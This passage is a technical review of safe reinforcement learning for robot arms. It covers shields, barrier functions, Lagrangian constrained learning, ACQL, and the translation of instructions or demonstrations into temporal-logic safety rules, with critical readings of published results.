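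Krasowski and colleagues tested these methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All the shielded learners stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still violated the safety constraints after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

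Projection did worse, partly because it puts every corrected action on the edge of the safe range. The learner then explores the edge too often and tends to reach states with fewer safe actions. Small numerical errors can also leave the optimisation without a solution. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, where the safe actions didn't fit the centred range as well.

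How the learner records a corrected action matters too. Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Some algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation, assume that their training data come from the current policy, and a replacement can be very different from anything that policy would choose.

Recording the proposed action and adding a fixed penalty for each correction gave the best results. On the quadrotor, this approach earned a higher average reward than the unshielded learners.

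Such a penalty is hard to set, however. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a simulated task in which a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance fell drastically. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the learners penalized for unsafe choices settled on a suboptimal path, while a learner without penalties found the best one.

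These comparisons may not carry over to arms. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, only three of which concerned robot arms, and none of their own benchmarks included an arm.

### Deadlines with moving targets

Yüksel and colleagues extend shielded learning to rules about places that move while the robot works. They call these constraints dynamic, although the formula itself stays fixed. In one simulation, the robot had to reach either of two moving chargers at least once in every window of 90 time steps:

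`G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger_1 ∨ charger_2)`

The robot has data on each charger's position, velocity and top speed, but not its future path. Training episodes start only from positions where the robot can meet every deadline even in the worst case. The barrier described earlier measures how much time the robot can spare and corrects the robot's actions as that time runs out. After each visit, the program removes the target from its list. If the rule offers a choice of next target, the program picks the one that leaves more time to spare.

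When the robot's speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to satisfy exactly, the program relaxes it by an amount ε, much as Cai and Vasile's does. If b is the spare time and starts at zero or above, Yüksel and colleagues prove that

b ≥ −ε/γ

where γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare time. With ε = 2 and γ = 0.5, for example, the robot would be at most 4 time steps late. But the program chooses ε during the run, so the theorem doesn't give a fixed limit on lateness in advance.

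During training, the robot satisfied the charger rule 99.56% of the time. A harder rule also required it to stay with two randomly moving targets for 10 steps each, within set time windows. It satisfied that rule in 95.2% of episodes, and most failures were late arrivals. Both rules reduced the reward for the robot's main job, because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned that reward.

A robot that reaches its charger late may do little harm, but an arm that must leave a press before the press closes needs a deadline that allows no delay. If an operator changed the formula during a run, the program would have to check again whether the robot could meet every deadline from its current position, which might no longer be possible.

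### A person who moves faster than the model allows

Thumm and Althoff didn't test a person who moves faster than 2 m/s, but we can estimate what would happen from their braking limits. For the joint that needs 0.225 seconds to stop, and ignoring measurement error, the shield starts braking when a hand is about 0.45 m from the space that the arm will pass through. A hand moving at 3 m/s covers that distance in 0.15 seconds, and the joint is still turning at about 0.6 rad/s at that point. A gripper 0.8 m from the joint would then be moving at 0.5 m/s and could hit the hand. Checking every 4 milliseconds doesn't prevent this, because the arm is already braking as hard as it can.

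Assuming a top hand speed of 3 m/s would restore the guarantee, but the arm would have to start braking when the hand was still 0.675 m away. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield that allows faster work near people by permitting some contact with a moving arm. The shield verifies that the arm's kinetic energy is below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part it might touch. It treats separately any contact that could trap a body part, because people tolerate much less force when they can't move away.

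A shield computed in advance can fail more badly when a person does something the model excludes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, such behaviour counts as a win for the shield, which only has to work where the model is correct. If the person in the six-state example went from "far" to "contact" in one step, the shield would enter a state that allows every action, and the arm could accelerate against the person. An engineer should therefore add a check that stops the arm when the model proves wrong. Thumm and Althoff's program is less prone to this problem because it starts each calculation from a new measurement of the person's position.

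### An object that the model omits

The workbench is the only fixed obstacle in Thumm and Althoff's simulation, and the program rejects target positions in which the arm would touch it. A glass jar placed on the bench would have no capsule, so the arm could hit it at full speed and still pass every check.

Tools cause a similar problem. Capsules that enclose only the person's body leave out a wrench that sticks out 30 cm beyond the hand. Adding 30 cm to the radius of the hand's capsule would cover the wrench in every orientation, but the arm would stop more often. No such margin protects a second person whom the cameras fail to detect. Krasowski and colleagues therefore argue that the perception system also needs to be verified, to show that its measurements stay within the assumed error.

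As in the hot-dog experiment, the guarantee also depends on how closely the arm follows its planned path. Thumm and Althoff assume it follows the path exactly, and cite earlier work on how to allow for deviations.

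## An arm that learns which actions break the rule

Barriers and shields need a way to predict an action's effects, such as equations for the arm's motion or a limit on how fast a person can move. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) describes an algorithm (ACQL) that needs neither. A simulated robot breaks the rule many times during training, and the algorithm learns from those runs which actions lead to a violation. The policy then chooses only among the remaining actions. ACQL modifies the standard constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

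### Reward with a limit on cost

A CMDP is a reinforcement learning problem with a second signal, the cost. It has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), a cost limit d and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards and costs less weight. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected value of Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) and J_C(π) is the same sum for the cost. To include a temporal-logic rule, an engineer can run the rule's automaton alongside the robot and charge a cost of 1 at every violating step.

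The limit applies to the average over many runs. If we ignore the discount, a policy that keeps the gripper inside a forbidden region for 20 steps in one run out of 20 has an average cost of 1. A policy that enters the region for one step in every run has the same average cost, so both meet a limit of 1.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

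L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The learner improves the policy to increase L, and a second, slower update adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size η is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. If the current policy has a cost of 35, λ rises to 0.6, and if the next has a cost of 20, λ falls to 0.55. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The title of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that the penalised problem has the same best value as the original, so in principle the conversion loses nothing.

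In practice, λ responds late to changes in the policy. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit. The high λ then makes the policy overcautious, λ falls, and the cost rises again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that these swings cause many violations during training. They reduced the swings by making λ also depend on the size of the current violation and on how fast the cost is changing.

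In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared both updates on eight simulated tasks. Neither was consistently better, and neither guarantees that the policy meets the limit. In one task, a robot had to reach goals among hazards with a cost limit of 10. The plain update produced an average cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6. The update from Stooke and colleagues produced a return of 22.3, but its cost of 27.5 was almost three times the limit. They also trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, and the best value depended strongly on the task.

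A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network tends to make the oscillations worse, so the paper adds a method to stabilise its training.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies multipliers to LTL rules. Automata monitor the rules and issue a weighted cost for each violation. The researchers report fewer violations overall, but one of their two test environments offers little support for this. In that environment, a robot moving among coloured zones had wall-hit rates of 4.3% and 4.7% with two versions of the method, compared with 3.7% for the same algorithm without constraints. With three seeds per method, these differences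 are within the margin of error. Wall hits are also a poor measure of rules such as "avoid blue until green".

### Splitting the automaton

ACQL starts by translating the formula into a *deterministic Büchi automaton*, which reads infinite runs and accepts those that visit an accepting state infinitely often. It has no multiplier and doesn't add up costs.

Suppose an arm has to stay out of a hot zone until it has pressed either of two off switches, and then has to reach a shelf:

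`¬hot_zone U ((switch_1 ∨ switch_2) ∧ X F shelf)`

Manganaris and colleagues use a navigation task of the same form as their example. The program first finds the trap states and then examines the transitions out of every other state:

- Transitions into a trap give the safety condition. Here the guard is `hot_zone`, so its negation, `¬hot_zone`, must hold.
- The remaining transitions to other states give the subgoals.

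| Automaton state | Condition that must hold | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| before pressing a switch | `¬hot_zone` | switch 1 or switch 2 |
| after pressing a switch | none | shelf |
| finished | none | shelf |

The constraints for the hot-dog robots also came from the trap transitions, but a barrier program enforced them using a model of the hand's motion. In ACQL, the learner receives a safety signal for each condition, equal to the condition's robustness. Until the arm presses a switch, this signal measures how far the hand is from the hot zone. After that, the hot zone no longer matters.

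The policy takes the physical state, the automaton state and the current subgoals as input. The reward is 1 for every step the robot spends near the final goal after completing the task, and 0 otherwise.

### The worst margin instead of the total cost

In a standard CMDP, the learner would have to predict the total cost that follows each action. ACQL instead predicts the smallest safety margin. The table compares the two measures on runs where a gripper should stay out of a wall. Margins are in centimetres, and each step inside the wall has a cost of 1.

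| Step | Run A: margin | Run A: cost | Run B: margin | Run B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole run | minimum −1 | sum 1 | minimum −1 | sum 3 |

A cost limit of 2 allows run A but not run B, although the gripper entered the wall in both. A limit of 0 rules out both runs, but a neural network rarely predicts a sum of exactly zero, so small errors would rule out safe actions too. To predict the sum, the network also has to learn how long the gripper will stay in the wall, which doesn't affect whether it breaks the rule.

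Discounting makes the sum even harder to use. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 to the sum, which is hard to distinguish from the network's errors.

The minimum is negative in both runs because both broke the rule. Its sign shows whether the robot will ever violate the condition, which is why Manganaris and colleagues describe safety as a *classification* problem. The network still learns from numerical margins, but the policy uses only whether the network's prediction is above zero. The same threshold works for every task, so an engineer doesn't have to choose a cost limit.

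However, the constraint applies to the expected minimum, which is also an average. Suppose an action leads to a minimum margin of 3 cm in 90% of runs and −2 cm in the rest. Its expected minimum is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5 cm, so it counts as safe even though it breaks the rule in one run out of ten. The sign of the expected minimum reliably shows whether an action breaks the rule only when the outcome of each action is certain.

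### Two values for every action

*Q-learning* estimates the value of taking each action in each state and then following the policy. ACQL uses separate neural networks to estimate two such values. Q_r is the expected discounted reward, and Q_c is the expected worst margin from that step on. The policy picks the action with the highest Q_r among those with Q_c above zero.

For example, the networks might give these values for four movements of a gripper:

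| Movement | Q_r | Q_c |
|---|---|---|
| forward | 61 | −0.3 |
| up | 55 | 0.2 |
| left | 48 | 0.4 |
| back | 40 | 0.7 |

The arm moves up. Moving forward has a higher expected reward, but the network predicts that it leads to a violation. If a Lagrangian method subtracted a penalty of λ for that violation, the arm would move forward whenever λ was below 6. In ACQL, no amount of reward can make up for a negative Q_c. If every action has a Q_c of zero or below, the robot takes the one with the highest Q_c.

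Both networks learn from recorded steps. After a step with reward r and margin c that leads to a new state, the targets are

- for Q_r: r + γ · Q_r(new state)
- for Q_c: (1 − γ_c) · c + γ_c · min(c, Q_c(new state))

where each value for the new state assumes the policy's next action. If γ_c were 1, the second target would simply be the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin predicted from then on.

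This target comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method that computes the worst future margin from known dynamics, assuming the best choices by the robot and the most harmful disturbances. The states with a positive value form the safe set, much like the states a shield allows. An arm has too many dimensions for the exact computation, so ACQL estimates the value from samples and averages over outcomes rather than assuming the worst one.

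*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why Fisac and colleagues added a discount to this calculation in 2019. Without the discount, the update isn't a *contraction*, so repeated updates may not bring different estimates closer together. Suppose a robot stands still 6 cm from a wall, but the network wrongly predicts a worst margin of −1. With γ_c = 1, the target is min(6, −1) = −1, so the error persists. With γ_c = 0.98, the target is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.86, and repeated updates raise the estimate toward 6.

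But discounting also makes the robot give less weight to distant violations. Suppose an action makes a 2 cm violation unavoidable, and the margin stays at 6 cm until it happens. If the violation is n steps away, the discounted value is 6 − 8 × γ_cⁿ. For γ_c = 0.98 and n = 15, this is about +0.09, so the action counts as safe. The value turns negative one step later, when it is too late to prevent the violation. This matters little for a slow gripper that can stop within a step or two, but a heavy, fast-moving arm may need more warning.

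ACQL starts with γ_c at 0.80 and raises it during training. Manganaris and colleagues found that they had to cap it slightly below 1 to learn accurate safety values, and used 0.98 in most experiments. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that the widely used discounted version only approximates the true reachability value. It also notes that learned values need many samples, which makes safety hard to guarantee while a robot is still learning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted update that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states correct, and reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical tests.

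### Learning from missed goals

Because the reward comes only at the end of the task, ACQL uses *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels failed attempts as successful attempts at a different goal.

Suppose the arm should move its gripper to a point 40 cm along a shelf but stops at 25 cm. The record of this attempt contains no reward. The program copies the record, replaces the goal with the 25 cm point, and assigns a reward of 1 to every step at which the gripper was close to that point. The copy is a valid example of how to reach 25 cm. Because the goal is one of the network's inputs, the network learns from examples with many goals how to reach positions in general, including 40 cm.

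Relabelling changes only the goals and rewards, so a run that went through a wall keeps its negative margins. Manganaris and colleagues also had to place the subgoals at random in each training run, because training was otherwise unstable.

When a step of the task has several subgoals, the program combines their values. If the robot has to reach all of them, Q_r is the smallest of the values, and if any one will do, it is the largest. For Q_c, the program takes the smallest value in both cases, which is the cautious choice.

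The networks account for only the current subgoals, so the arm can make inefficient choices. In the hot-zone task, it would head for the nearer switch even if the other one was on the way to the shelf.

### Tests on three simulated robots

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. There were five types of task, three of which had a safety rule:

- *Avoid*: reach a goal and never enter a forbidden region.
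- *Avoid, then free*: stay out of the region until reaching the first goal, then go to a second goal.
- *Loop*: visit two goals in turn, over and over, and never enter the region.

The forbidden regions existed only in the formulas, so the robots could move through them and had to learn to avoid them from the safety signal alone.

One baseline, the Logical Options Framework, learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward at every step that breaks the rule. The other uses reward machines with extra shaping rewards and ends the run at the first violation. The team trained ACQL for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds, then ran each policy 16 times for 1,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of runs that satisfied the whole formula or, for the loop task, stayed safe and completed at least one loop.

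| Robot | Task | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Avoid | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Point mass | Avoid, then free | 60.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Point mass | Loop | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadcopter | Avoid | 95.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| Quadcopter | Avoid, then free | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadcopter | Loop | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged | Avoid | 85.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Four-legged | Avoid, then free | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
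| Four-legged | Loop | 77.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the two task types without a safety rule, the penalty baseline succeeded in 76 to 100% of runs, and on one of them, with the point mass, it beat ACQL 98.8% to 83.8%. It could evidently reach goals, so the sharp drop in its success rate on the other tasks has to do with how it handles safety. The team tried only one penalty size, however, and a smaller one might have worked better. The reward machine did badly even without safety rules, so its results are weak evidence of whether ending a run at a violation is a good way to teach safety.

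The success rates combine safety and completion, so the table doesn't show whether a failed ACQL run entered the forbidden region or just didn't reach its goal.

The results behind the averages also vary widely between seeds. The 60% for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five seeds, which is possible only if three of the trained policies succeeded in every run and the other two never did. An engineer who trained a single policy for this task would have had a substantial chance of getting one that never succeeded.

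Manganaris and colleagues didn't compare ACQL with Lagrangian methods because, they say, standard versions can't handle rules that change during a task. Their closest test replaced the minimum margin with a summed cost and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They tried cost limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and kept the best. Success on the tasks with safety rules, excluding the loop, fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The six corresponding results in the table above average 87.5%, not 75.4%, but the drop is large either way.

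Removing hindsight relabelling had a similar effect, cutting success from 91.5% to 12.9% over all tasks except the loop. The two results suggest that ACQL needs both relabelling, so that the robot learns to reach its goals, and the minimum margin, so that it has a usable estimate of which actions are safe.

### A UR5e arm in a cabinet

For a test on an arm, the team trained a policy to move the end effector of a simulated UR5e, a six-joint arm, through a storage cabinet. It had to reach three positions in order without entering the wall or the table:

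`F (p1 ∧ X F (p2 ∧ X F p3)) ∧ G ¬(in_wall ∨ in_table)`

The policy had six actions, which moved the end effector up, down, left, right, forwards or backwards. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and spent an average of 908 of the 1,000 steps near the final position. The team then ran the same policy successfully on a physical UR5e in a real cabinet.

This shows that a policy trained with ACQL can run on a real arm, but the test was narrow. There were only sixteen simulated runs, and the paper gives no success rate for the physical arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the policy chose its actions from the state of the simulation, so the test didn't show how measurement errors would affect the policy. The arm didn't grasp anything, and nothing else in the cabinet moved. The safety condition also stayed the same, although handling conditions that change is one of ACQL's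 main claimed advantages.

Controlling the joints directly would be harder because ACQL compares the values of all available actions. This is easy with six actions, but if each of seven joints could move forwards, move backwards or stay still, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Continuous joint speeds would need a different way to find the best safe action.

The method can only handle rules that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent. This excludes `F G all_objects_in_r2`, the formula from the experiment in which a person moved an arm's blocks. Manganaris and colleagues plan to try more expressive automata.

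### What the convergence proof covers

Manganaris and colleagues prove that Q_r and Q_c converge with probability 1 to the values of an optimal policy that respects the constraint. The proof assumes that:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite
- the algorithm updates every combination of state and action infinitely often
- every state has at least one action that counts as safe
- Q_c learns fastest, Q_r learns more slowly, and γ_c approaches 1 more slowly still

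None of the experiments met all these conditions. The robots had continuous positions, neural networks approximated the values, training stopped after a fixed number of steps, and γ_c stopped at its cap. The proof therefore supports the design of the algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policies are safe. A policy can also reach a state unlike any in its training data, where Q_c may be positive for an action that breaks the rule.

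The proof does not guarantee safety during training either. Its second condition requires the robot to keep trying unsafe actions so that the algorithm can update their values too. In the experiments, the robot ignored both networks and chose a random action 10% of the time. Even its other choices were unreliable at first, because Q_c had not yet learned which actions break the rule. A simulated gripper can pass through a cabinet wall thousands of times without damage, but a real arm trained this way would hit the cabinet, which would have to withstand the collisions.

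## Rules taken from instructions and demonstrations

Every method so far assumes that the formula an engineer wrote is correct. A shield strictly enforces even a wrong formula, so its guarantee is only as good as the formula. Kim and colleagues count omitted constraints and misunderstood goals as safety failures in their own right, because either can make an otherwise plausible run unsafe.

The problem gets harder when nobody writes the formula by hand. People who want an arm to tidy a kitchen will tell it or show it what to do, and a program must work out the formula from that.

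### From an instruction to a motion

In *STeP*, Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, to write the rule in STL. The model takes images and text as input and must build the formula from a fixed library of predicates, such as whether the gripper has grasped an object.

Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl in the drawer within a minute, and keep away from the glass". The researchers explain their system with a similar drawer task. It would handle this one as follows:

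1. The model chooses the predicates `drawer_open`, `grasped`, `placed` and `clear`. The instruction doesn't say how far "away" is, so the model also has to choose a distance, say 5 cm.
2. It writes the formula `G[0,60] clear ∧ F[0,20] drawer_open ∧ F[20,40] grasped ∧ F[40,60] placed`.
3. A program splits the formula into three subtasks. Each has one "eventually" goal and a copy of the "always" clause, so the glass stays protected throughout.
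4. A fixed table matches each goal to a skill, for example `grasped` to picking up.
5. A motion planner finds a collision-free path for the joints, and a controller follows it.

Ten times a second, the controller plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement and performs the first action. It minimises

deviation from the path + effort − λ · robustness

where λ is a fixed weight. The rule is therefore one term in a sum and not a hard limit. For example, suppose the planned path passes 4 cm from the glass, which gives a robustness of −1. A detour at 6 cm would raise the robustness to 1 but add 3 to the other costs. The controller takes the detour only if 2λ is greater than 3.

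Once the arm holds the bowl, the program adds the bowl's shape to the arm's for collision checks. The hot-dog robots did not do this, so they could have hit the grill with a ketchup bottle.

A monitor calculates the robustness during the run. If the arm comes too close to the glass, drops the bowl or misses a deadline, the model receives a log of recent images and robustness values and revises the plan. In one test, the arm had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. With up to three revisions, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log.

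### Results with and without the formula

To test the system, Torshizi and colleagues added rules to tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The resulting benchmark, LIBERO-Constrained, has 49 task-requirement pairs. The requirement is spatial in 23 of them (such as a keep-out region), logical in 8 (such as a required order), temporal in 11 (such as a wait or deadline) and mixed in 7.

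One baseline was SmolVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to actions. The other was STeP without STL, in which the vision-language model writes a cost function for the controller from the same predicates.

| | SmolVLA | STeP without STL | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 35% | 27% | 88% |
| Violation rate | 53% | 55% | 20% |
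| Safe success | 14% | 20% | 80% |
| Safe success, spatial | 22% | 17% | 74% |
| Safe success, logical | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Safe success, temporal | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Safe success, mixed | 0% | 0% | 86% |

These percentages are consistent with a single run per combination. If so, STeP succeeded safely in 39 of 49 runs, and 4 of its 43 completed runs broke a rule, compared with 10 of SmolVLA's 17. The figures for STeP without STL fit 51 runs better than 49, so that version may have been tested on a slightly different set of tasks.

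The comparison with SmolVLA favours STeP, because STeP read the objects' positions from the simulator while SmolVLA worked from images. Comparing STeP with a version of itself without STL is fairer, but that version completed so few tasks that many of its failures may have had little to do with the rules. On the LIBERO tasks with no added rules, STeP succeeded 82% of the time, less than SmolVLA (87%) and a stronger VLA called π0.5 (97%).

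The team also tested STeP on a physical UR3e arm, with a depth camera to locate the objects. The four categories of task were avoiding certain regions, sorting objects, sharing the workspace and handling fragile objects. STeP had a higher rate of safe success than the version without STL in all four, and the largest gain was 45 percentage points, on fragile objects. These tests didn't include SmolVLA. The paper reports only safe success for them, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from fewer violations and how much from more completed tasks.

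None of these tests measures translation separately, although one result may reflect translation errors. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with altered scenes and tasks, STeP succeeded in 54 to 89% of runs in five of six conditions but only 16% in the sixth, where the goal itself could change, for example from opening something to turning it on. Torshizi and colleagues suspect that changes in wording there can easily make the model choose the wrong goal predicate.

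### A translation that loses "until"

The table shows a correct formula and two mistranslations of the instruction "keep the jar on the table until its lid is on, then put it on the shelf". Each formula is checked on two runs. In the first, the robot closes the jar before lifting it, and in the second, it closes the jar only once the jar is on the shelf.

| Formula | Closes first | Lifts first |
|---|---|---|
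| `(¬lifted W lid_on) ∧ F on_shelf` | satisfied | violated |
| `F lid_on ∧ F on_shelf` | satisfied | satisfied |
| `G ¬lifted ∧ F lid_on ∧ F on_shelf` | violated | violated |

The second formula drops "until" and keeps only the two results. A planner may then carry the open jar to the shelf, and a monitor using the same formula will report no violation. The third formula replaces "until" with "always". If the arm has to lift the jar to reach the shelf, no motion satisfies this formula, so the planner fails and somebody investigates. People often discover overly strict translations this way, but an overly loose one can go unnoticed until something spills.

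Such errors become more common as formulas get more complex. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for SpaTiaL, a logic that combines STL operators with geometric predicates such as "left of" and "inside". The robustness of "inside" depends on the objects' radii and the distance between their centres. If the centre of a ball of radius 3 cm is 2 cm from the centre of a bowl of radius 8 cm, and the rule requires a 1 cm margin, the robustness is (8 − 1) − (2 + 3) = 2 cm.

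Language models usually write a formula as a single string, so they have to match brackets while working out the logic. Luo and colleagues instead have the model output a tree of operators and predicates, which a program then converts into a formula. They fine-tuned several models on both formats and tested each on 150 sentences per level of complexity.

| Model | Format | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
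|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | string | 98.4% | 82.6% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | tree | 97.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | string | 97.7% | 86.2% | 58.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | tree | 99.2% | 92.6% | 73.0% |

Depth is the maximum level of nesting in the formula. GPT-5.2, given five examples but no fine-tuning, fell from 73.9% at depth 2 to 18.0% at depth 4 when it wrote strings. With the tree format, it reached 42.0% at depth 4.

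Everyday instructions may be harder than the test sentences, which Luo and colleagues created by generating random formulas, turning them into English with fixed templates and having a language model paraphrase the results. Their template for "until" states explicitly that the second condition becomes true. Someone who asks for the jar to stay on the table "until its lid is on" may not have considered whether the lid must ever go on, which strong until requires and weak until does not.

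### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

Some rules are easier to show than to describe. *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning; Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers a formula in truncated LTL from demonstrations, without a template for its structure. The method is a game between a program that proposes rules and a learner that tries to maximize reward while obeying them.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, and the demonstrator always avoids red regions and stays out of blue ones until reaching a green one. The robot doesn't know this rule. The game might go as follows:

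1. The learner takes the shortest path, straight through a red region.
2. The program looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and the learner's runs violate. It finds "always avoid red".
3. The learner trains under this rule and finds a shortcut through blue.
4. The program now adds "avoid blue until green".

Each shortcut that the demonstrator didn't take is evidence of a possible rule. To find formulas, the program uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and gives each one the score

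(share of the learner's runs that violate it) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies it, otherwise 0)

A formula that rejects 8 of 10 runs and accepts every demonstration scores 0.8, but one that rejects all 10 runs but also one demonstration scores 0. The program subtracts points for long formulas. It then makes new formulas from the highest-scoring ones by swapping parts between them or by inserting, replacing or deleting operators. A separate search sets the numerical thresholds.

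The learner trains on product states with a Lagrange multiplier. Because the program evaluates a formula only on complete runs, it spreads the penalty for a violation evenly over every step. After four or five rounds, it chooses the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known rules. For each task, they took one learned formula, collected 1,000 runs that obeyed it, and counted how many broke the true rule. Using only runs that obeyed the formula let them separate errors in the formula from failures to follow it.

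| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Runs breaking the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points only | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep a tilted peg against the hole and the gripper's jaw | 100 | 11.2% |

They then used the learned rules to train new policies in unfamiliar settings. The method had the lowest violation rate on every task, while almost all the baselines broke the true rule in over 85.9% of runs. On the peg task, however, its violation rate was still 63.3%. The demonstrations for that task used a shallow hole tilted by at most 10 degrees, while the new holes were tilted by 45 or 90 degrees. Most violations were small. Cho and colleagues attribute them partly to the Lagrangian learner, which can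 allow violations when they increase reward. Since only 11.2% of the runs that obeyed the sample formula broke the true rule, the learner was probably a bigger problem than the formula.

A physical Panda arm also inserted the peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. For each hole, the arm trained for four hours under the learned rule. The paper presents these as demonstrations and gives no success rate.

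### A habit mistaken for a rule

The scoring method can't distinguish a rule from a demonstrator's habit. Suppose the cup passes to the left of a vase in all 20 demonstrations because the demonstrator was standing on that side, and the learner finds a shorter path on the right. The rule "Always stay to the left of the vase" then accepts every demonstration and rejects all of the learner's runs, so it gets the top score of 1 before any deduction for length. If someone later moves the vase against the left wall, the rule leaves the arm no permitted path.

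A single demonstration on the right would reduce that formula's score to 0, so engineers should vary everything they don't want the robot to treat as a rule. But one careless demonstration can eliminate a real rule in the same way.

The formula learned for the peg contains what looks like such a habit. The true rule requires that at some moment the peg is tilted by more than 34.88 degrees and keeps the required contact from then on. The learned rule also requires the tilt at that moment to be below 39.44 degrees. If a peg in steady contact went from 45 degrees at one measurement to 30 at the next, it could satisfy the true rule but would break the learned one.

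### Thresholds from labelled runs

Safe demonstrations don't show how far a robot can go before it becomes unsafe. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use unsafe runs as well. An engineer supplies an STL template with unknown thresholds, ten safe runs and ten unsafe runs. The program fits the thresholds and trains a policy under the resulting rule. An expert labels 50 of the policy's runs as safe or unsafe, and the cycle repeats until enough of the runs are safe. The new runs are useful because the policy that produces them exploits any error in the current rule.

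The researchers tested this on three simulated tasks, none of which involved a robot arm. A program with access to the true rule provided the labels in place of the expert, so the labels contained no human errors.

In one task, a robot had to stay between −1.20 and 1.0 on one axis, and the program learned limits of −0.93 and 1.064. The learned lower limit is stricter than necessary, and the upper one lets the robot leave the safe area. In another task, the true speed limit was 3.21 and the learned limit was 3.35, about 4% too high. The learned speed rule still classified every labelled run correctly, presumably because no run had a top speed between the two limits. A perfect score on test runs is therefore weak evidence about behaviour near a boundary unless some of the runs come close to it.

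The robot averaged 8.4 violations per episode with the learned limits, 1.4 with the true limits, and 390 with no rule. Yifru and Baheri state that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

### Checking a formula before using it

Syntax checks are the easiest safeguard. Before Luo and colleagues' program converts a tree into a formula, it checks that each operator has the right number of parts and that every time interval is valid. A tree that passes always gives a well-formed formula, but that formula can still have the wrong meaning, as in the jar translation that lost its "until". A check for contradictions, like the one on the hot-dog recipe, finds some overly strict formulas but also misses this error.

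Another option is to estimate how likely a translation is to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, have a language model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the instruction. For the faulty jar formula, the model might produce "the lid is eventually on and the jar is eventually on the shelf", which omits the order. They also translate the instruction several times and measure how often the results agree. The repeated translations can expose guesses, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

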